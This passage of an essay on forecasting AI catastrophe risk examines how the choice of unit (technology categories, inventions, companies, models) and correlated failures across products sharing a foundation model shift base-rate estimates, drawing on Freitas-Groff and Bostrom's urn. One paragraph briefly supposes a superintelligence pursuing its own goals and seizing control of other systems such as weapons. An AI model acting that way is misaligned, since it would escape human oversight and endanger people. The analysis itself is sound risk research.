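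| | Past counted as 10 categories | Past counted as 90 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| AI entered as one case | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| AI entered as nine cases | 27% | 4.6% |

With m new cases after N past ones, the chance of at least one extinction is approximately

1 − √(N / (N + m))

The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of m to N, so splitting both sides to the same degree makes little difference. Splitting only the past technologies makes AI look safe, while splitting only AI makes it look very dangerous. The first mistake is probably easier to make, because long lists of past inventions are easy to find and "AI" is a single word. An example of the second is listing chatbots, drones and recommender systems separately, then comparing them with whole fields such as "biotechnology" and "nuclear physics".

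Matching the units doesn't make 4.6% a good estimate. Under a flat prior, which adds one full extinction and one full survival to the record, the estimate for the category after the tenth would be 8.3% instead of 4.5%. Freitas-Groff says his figures for this class depend heavily on the prior, and suggests treating them as an upper bound because they ignore everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

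A clean record of this length is also weak evidence. If every threatening category had a 37% chance of ending humanity, humanity would still have a 1% chance of surviving ten of them. And any forecaster will find a record without a human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural threats such as asteroids, but it applies to inventions too.

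A base rate also depends on whether risk is counted per event or per year. Freitas-Groff starts with an estimate that a biological attack in wartime has about a 1 in 11,500 chance of killing everyone. He counts six such attacks in two centuries, which makes the risk about 1 in 383,000 per year. A forecaster who uses this precedent must decide whether the arrival of superhuman AI is like an attack or like a year in which an attack might happen. Treating it like an attack gives a risk 33 times as high.

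### Humans among the apes

Freitas-Groff bases his most alarming figures on what happened to large animals, such as mammoths, after humans reached their part of the world. About half of the species died out. If the arrival of humans is the only relevant case, the base rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have not driven anything extinct. The average rate is 6.25% across all eight species and 0.11% across about 450 species of primate.

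He also repeats the calculation with genera, the larger groups to which biologists assign species. Humans then account for the loss of 67% of the large animals' genera. The average is 17% over the four genera of great apes and 0.9% over 72 genera of primates. Counting the same animals by genus therefore makes the primate average more than eight times as high.

The eight great ape species together caused a 50% loss of large animals, even though gorillas were harmless. Adding harmless species to the list lowers the average loss per species but doesn't change the total. In the same way, releasing a thousand safe AI models alongside one dangerous model would lower the average risk per model but not the risk from the dangerous one.

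The 6.25% figure would suit a forecaster who knew only that another species of great ape was about to appear, not whether it would be more like humans or gorillas. People who worry about superintelligence think they know more, because they define it as the most intelligent thing around. Freitas-Groff points out that humans, who may be an exception, are also the most intelligent species, so the threat from a superintelligence might be larger than the average implies.

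Splitting the human case by continent is more informative than the division into primate species because it separates cases by how suddenly humans arrived, which may have caused the difference in extinctions. According to Freitas-Groff, humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. He compares this to the worry that AI might improve too suddenly for people to adapt.

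These extinctions also took thousands of years, so almost none of them would fall within a fifty-year forecast. Freitas-Groff expects superhuman AI to act faster than early humans did, so he also measures time by the amount of computation that brains or machines perform. On that measure, fifty years is long enough for all of the damage. He gives weight to both measures, but a forecaster who used only calendar time would get a base rate close to zero from the human case.

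### Incidents and their denominators

The record of existing AI looks like a more promising source of base rates, because it includes real accidents to count. Freitas-Groff used a database that classes an incident as "critical" if it killed or nearly killed many people, or caused serious national or global disruption. Of all AI companies since 1982, 0.03% had a critical incident, compared with 11% of major AI companies.

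Those rates imply roughly five companies out of 14,500, and one major company out of nine. The second rate therefore depends on a single company. The first includes thousands of companies that may never have made anything capable of serious harm.

Freitas-Groff then estimated the probability of at least one critical incident if history ran again, assuming that companies fail independently. It is 65% for the major companies and 99.3% for all companies. The probability is higher for all companies, despite their much lower incident rate, because there are so many more of them. When he used AI patents or research papers as the unit, the probability rounded to 100%.

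He noticed the same effect in his estimates of extinction risk. They were ten to a hundred times higher when he treated each company, patent or publication as a separate AI system with its own risk than when he considered only whether anyone built superhuman AI. He calls the assumption of independence unrealistic. Even without that assumption, extrapolating from existing incidents is unreliable, since none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data on deaths.

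An incident count needs a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with driverless cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A company whose cars drive ten times as far can have more crashes even if its software is better. One study they cite accounted for mileage by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless operation with a benchmark for human drivers. But they say that showing a difference in severe crashes, which are rare, would take hundreds of millions of miles. The roads, weather and cities also have to match, because a rate from one set of conditions may not hold in another.

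Miles driven can serve as the denominator of an incident rate for driverless cars, but not for most other kinds of AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles for driverless cars, but for deepfakes it estimates how many people have the software from the number of developers who have starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. There is no obvious way to combine these two measures, and nobody has a common denominator for all of AI, so forecasters almost have to split AI into separate technologies when they estimate incident rates.

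The numerator also depends on the unit. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents but 5,300 reports of them, so counting reports instead of incidents would give a total more than four times as large. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns researchers that this database and the OECD's use slightly different definitions of an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of 487 failures and attacks involving AI agents, in which a malware campaign gets one record whether it hit one victim or thousands. Its compilers say that none of their counts estimates how often such failures occur.

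People who build incident databases also have to decide which companies to hold responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided or deployed the AI system, but not to the maker of a general-purpose model inside it. If ten firms built products on one faulty model, their failures would appear under ten names. Adding the model makers did not change that study's results, which concern what companies disclose to investors, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the ten failures had separate causes.

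### Average risk and the risk of at least one

Invented catastrophe rates for the past technologies in the earlier scoring table show what lumping does when the units on both sides are reasonable. Suppose that the rate is zero for the internet, 1% for land mines, 2% for industrial chemistry and 10% for engineered pathogens, all over the same period. Each kind of AI takes the rate of its nearest neighbour:

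| Case | Nearest neighbour | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI as one case | Industrial chemistry | 2% |
| Recommender system | Internet | 0% |
| Language model | Internet | 0% |
| Autonomous weapon | Land mines | 1% |
| Superintelligence | Engineered pathogens | 10% |

The average of the four kinds is 2.75%, which looks reassuringly close to the 2% for AI as one case. But if the kinds fail independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

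1 − (1 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.90) = 10.9%

These three percentages measure different things. The 2.75% is the chance that one kind of AI, chosen at random, causes a catastrophe. Few people need that figure, though it would suit an inspector who could examine only one kind and picked it at random. The 10.9% is the chance that at least one kind of AI causes a catastrophe, which is what most people mean by the risk from AI.

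The 2% is also meant as an answer to that question, since industrial chemistry's rate covers the whole field, including fertilisers and explosives. The fair comparison is therefore between 2% and 10.9%. The lumped figure is lower because it averages superintelligence's score with those of three less dangerous kinds of AI.

The 10.9% also assumes that someone builds a superintelligence during the period. If the chance of that is one half, superintelligence contributes 5% instead of 10%, and the total falls to about 6%. Without superintelligence, the total would be 1%. Because nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, two forecasters who disagree about the total should first discuss whether pathogens are a fair comparison for it and how likely it is to be built. Whether to group the other three kinds together matters much less. If they are treated as one case, their nearest neighbour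 is the land mine, and the total happens to be 10.9% again.

A forecaster who splits AI further also has to split the risk. Suppose language models as a whole have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the forecaster relabels them as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators and gives each one 3%, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 8.7%, although only the labels have changed. The 3% covered the whole group, so each product should get about 1%.

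### When systems fail together

The calculation of "at least one" has so far assumed that different kinds of AI fail independently. Suppose that four kinds each have a 3% chance of failing catastrophically. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11.5%. If they share the same weakness and can only fail together, it is 3%. In an intermediate case, a common fault might have a 1.5% chance of bringing down all four, with separate faults making up the rest of each kind's 3%.

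| | Independent | Half of the risk shared | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 11.5% | 7.4% | 3% |
| All four fail | Less than 1 in a million | 1.5% | 3% |

Shared weaknesses make a catastrophe less likely but worse, so the fall from 11.5% to 3% is not good news. The expected number of failures is the same in every column, but failures happen together when the kinds share weaknesses. For a hospital that can switch to another system when one breaks, the second row matters more than the first.

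A forecaster can set limits on the chance of at least one failure without knowing how the risks depend on each other. It can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of all the risks. For four kinds of AI with a 3% risk each, the limits are 3% and 12%, so dependence could change the answer fourfold. For the kinds in the scoring table, the limits are 10% and 11%, and dependence hardly matters because superintelligence accounts for most of the risk. The dispute over shared failures therefore matters only when several kinds of AI carry similar amounts of risk.

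The outcomes of the nine AI cases would be correlated even if the inventions had nothing in common, because nobody knows the true rate at which such cases cause extinction. If the rate is low, all nine are probably safe, and if it is high, several may be dangerous. This is why entering AI as nine cases against ten categories gave 27% in the table of categories and inventions, lower than the 34% it would give if the forecaster knew that each case had a 1 in 22 chance of causing extinction.

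### Many products, one model

Concern about shared failures in AI began with decisions about people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when many employers or lenders choose applicants with the same algorithm, the group's decisions can get worse overall without any accident or attack, even if the algorithm is more accurate than whatever each firm would have used alone.

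Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared components lead different systems to fail the same people. They found that sharing training data reliably had this effect. The results for shared foundation models were mixed and depended significantly on how developers adapted the model to each task. Two products built on one model therefore don't necessarily have the same faults, which is one reason to split by product.

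Two products built on different models may still have the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, especially with each other.

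*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern among language models acting as traders in financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Sharing a provider did not predict correlation, whereas it had a modest effect in the earlier study. In both studies, better models failed more alike. If that continues, buying from several suppliers will protect users less and less, and counting each company's model as an independent case will become harder to defend.

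Research on monoculture has also found that highly accurate models need not make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that there are often many equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. Developers could in principle choose models for their differences, but they have little reason to if each is trying to build the best one.

Insurers have a direct interest in the answer because their business depends on customers not all having accidents at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes how one change to a model, such as an update that makes it invent facts in reply to certain questions, would simultaneously affect every insured company that uses it. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price a failure that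 starts with an AI provider and spreads to many.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is slightly more optimistic about faults within one provider, because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways. But it also describes a shared risk that doesn't depend on a fault. When Anthropic released its Mythos model, agents gained new abilities, and the risks facing many businesses changed at the same time. An attacker with a better model can threaten even companies that have never bought AI.

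Assessing AI agents one at a time can miss their combined risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) asks whether hundreds of coding assistants on the same foundation model could together cause losses greater than a bank can bear, even if each assistant looks acceptable by itself. The natural unit for that question is the whole group of assistants.

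This research supports treating products that share a general-purpose model as partly one case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a few models already support applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it.

The research gives much less support for treating all kinds of AI that way. Neither a video recommender with its own purpose-built network nor a missile guided by a small onboard program would inherit a language model's faults. The studies also measure wrong answers on tests, rejected applicants and bad trades. Nobody knows whether systems that give the same wrong answer to an exam question would also cause disasters together, and their shared wrong answers are weak evidence that they would.

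A forecaster could deal with this by separating the causes. Faults in a widely used model, and the new abilities it gives attackers, would go in one row covering every affected product. Faults in a product's own design, operators or physical equipment would stay in that product's row. The forecaster would then calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from rows that are closer to independent than rows divided only by product or by company.

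Superintelligence doesn't fit neatly into such a scheme. If it could pursue its own goals, it might take control of other systems and cause weapons that had been safe on their own to fail. A forecaster couldn't estimate that risk from the weapons' record. Adding the resulting disaster to both rows would also be wrong, because it would count one event twice.

### Bostrom's urn

The urn model of technological risk in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) has the same problem with units. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. He leaves open whether the urn contains a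 black ball but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

Bostrom's urn metaphor suggests that every new invention, or ball drawn from the urn, carries some risk of catastrophe, and that the risk adds up. The size of that risk depends on what counts as one ball. Bostrom uses "technology" in its broadest sense, which includes scientific ideas, ways of organising people and even ideologies. On that definition, humanity has drawn an enormous number of balls without a disaster, so the chance that the next one is black, meaning catastrophic, must be tiny. If a ball is something as broad as nuclear physics or AI, humanity has drawn only a few, and the record is much weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

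The two versions can still give the same forecast. Suppose the coming century brings as many inventions as all of history so far. With Freitas-Groff's prior, the chance of at least one black ball is then about 29%, whether a ball is a single idea or a whole field. The chance depends on the ratio of balls still to come to balls already drawn, so the unit cancels if the forecaster uses it for both. The 29% comes mostly from the prior, so nobody should take it as an estimate.

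The choice of unit cancels out only if the rates of large and small inventions change in proportion. If small inventions now come much faster than they used to, but entirely new fields don't, the number still to come will look large when counted in small inventions but modest when counted in fields. AI could have this effect by producing many new results within existing fields. A forecaster would then have to decide whether danger comes mostly from new fields or from small inventions within existing ones.

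To make the picture more realistic, Bostrom imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others with it. This is a fair description of general-purpose models, since a model that learns to write better software also becomes more useful to hackers. Balls that come out together are not separate draws, so counting them separately would overstate the number of chances for disaster, but it would be worse to count them as one white ball because the first to appear was useful.

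Bostrom's history of nuclear weapons shows that one technology can carry several separate risks. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but correctly calculated that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. A table that lists "nuclear weapons" as one entry records a single technology that humanity survived and omits the separate occasions on which survival depended on a correct calculation.

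The chance of catastrophe also depends on how many people can use a technology. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. The bomb would be no more powerful than a real one, but cities would not last long, because somebody would use it. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He points out that when people decide independently whether to do something, the chance that at least one of them does it approaches certainty as their number grows.

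How dangerous a technology is can depend on who has access to it. If a model that could help design a pathogen stays inside one laboratory, the number of possible attackers is small. If its developer publishes it for anyone to download, the number may be in the millions, but a forecaster counting technologies would still count one model. For deliberate misuse, the number of people with access is probably more useful than the number of technologies, and in most cases it is also easier to find.

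Whether anyone has yet drawn a black ball depends on the unit of analysis. Bostrom finds no clear case of a civilisation that its own inventions destroyed, but he notes that European ships and weapons could be regarded as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If humanity is the only case, the record contains no disasters, and the estimate depends entirely on the prior. If each civilisation is a case, the record contains several disasters, all caused by inventions that came from elsewhere. Those cases are weak evidence of how often inventors destroy themselves. They are closer to Freitas-Groff's record of newly arrived species, and a forecaster who uses both should check that the same human migrations are not counted twice.
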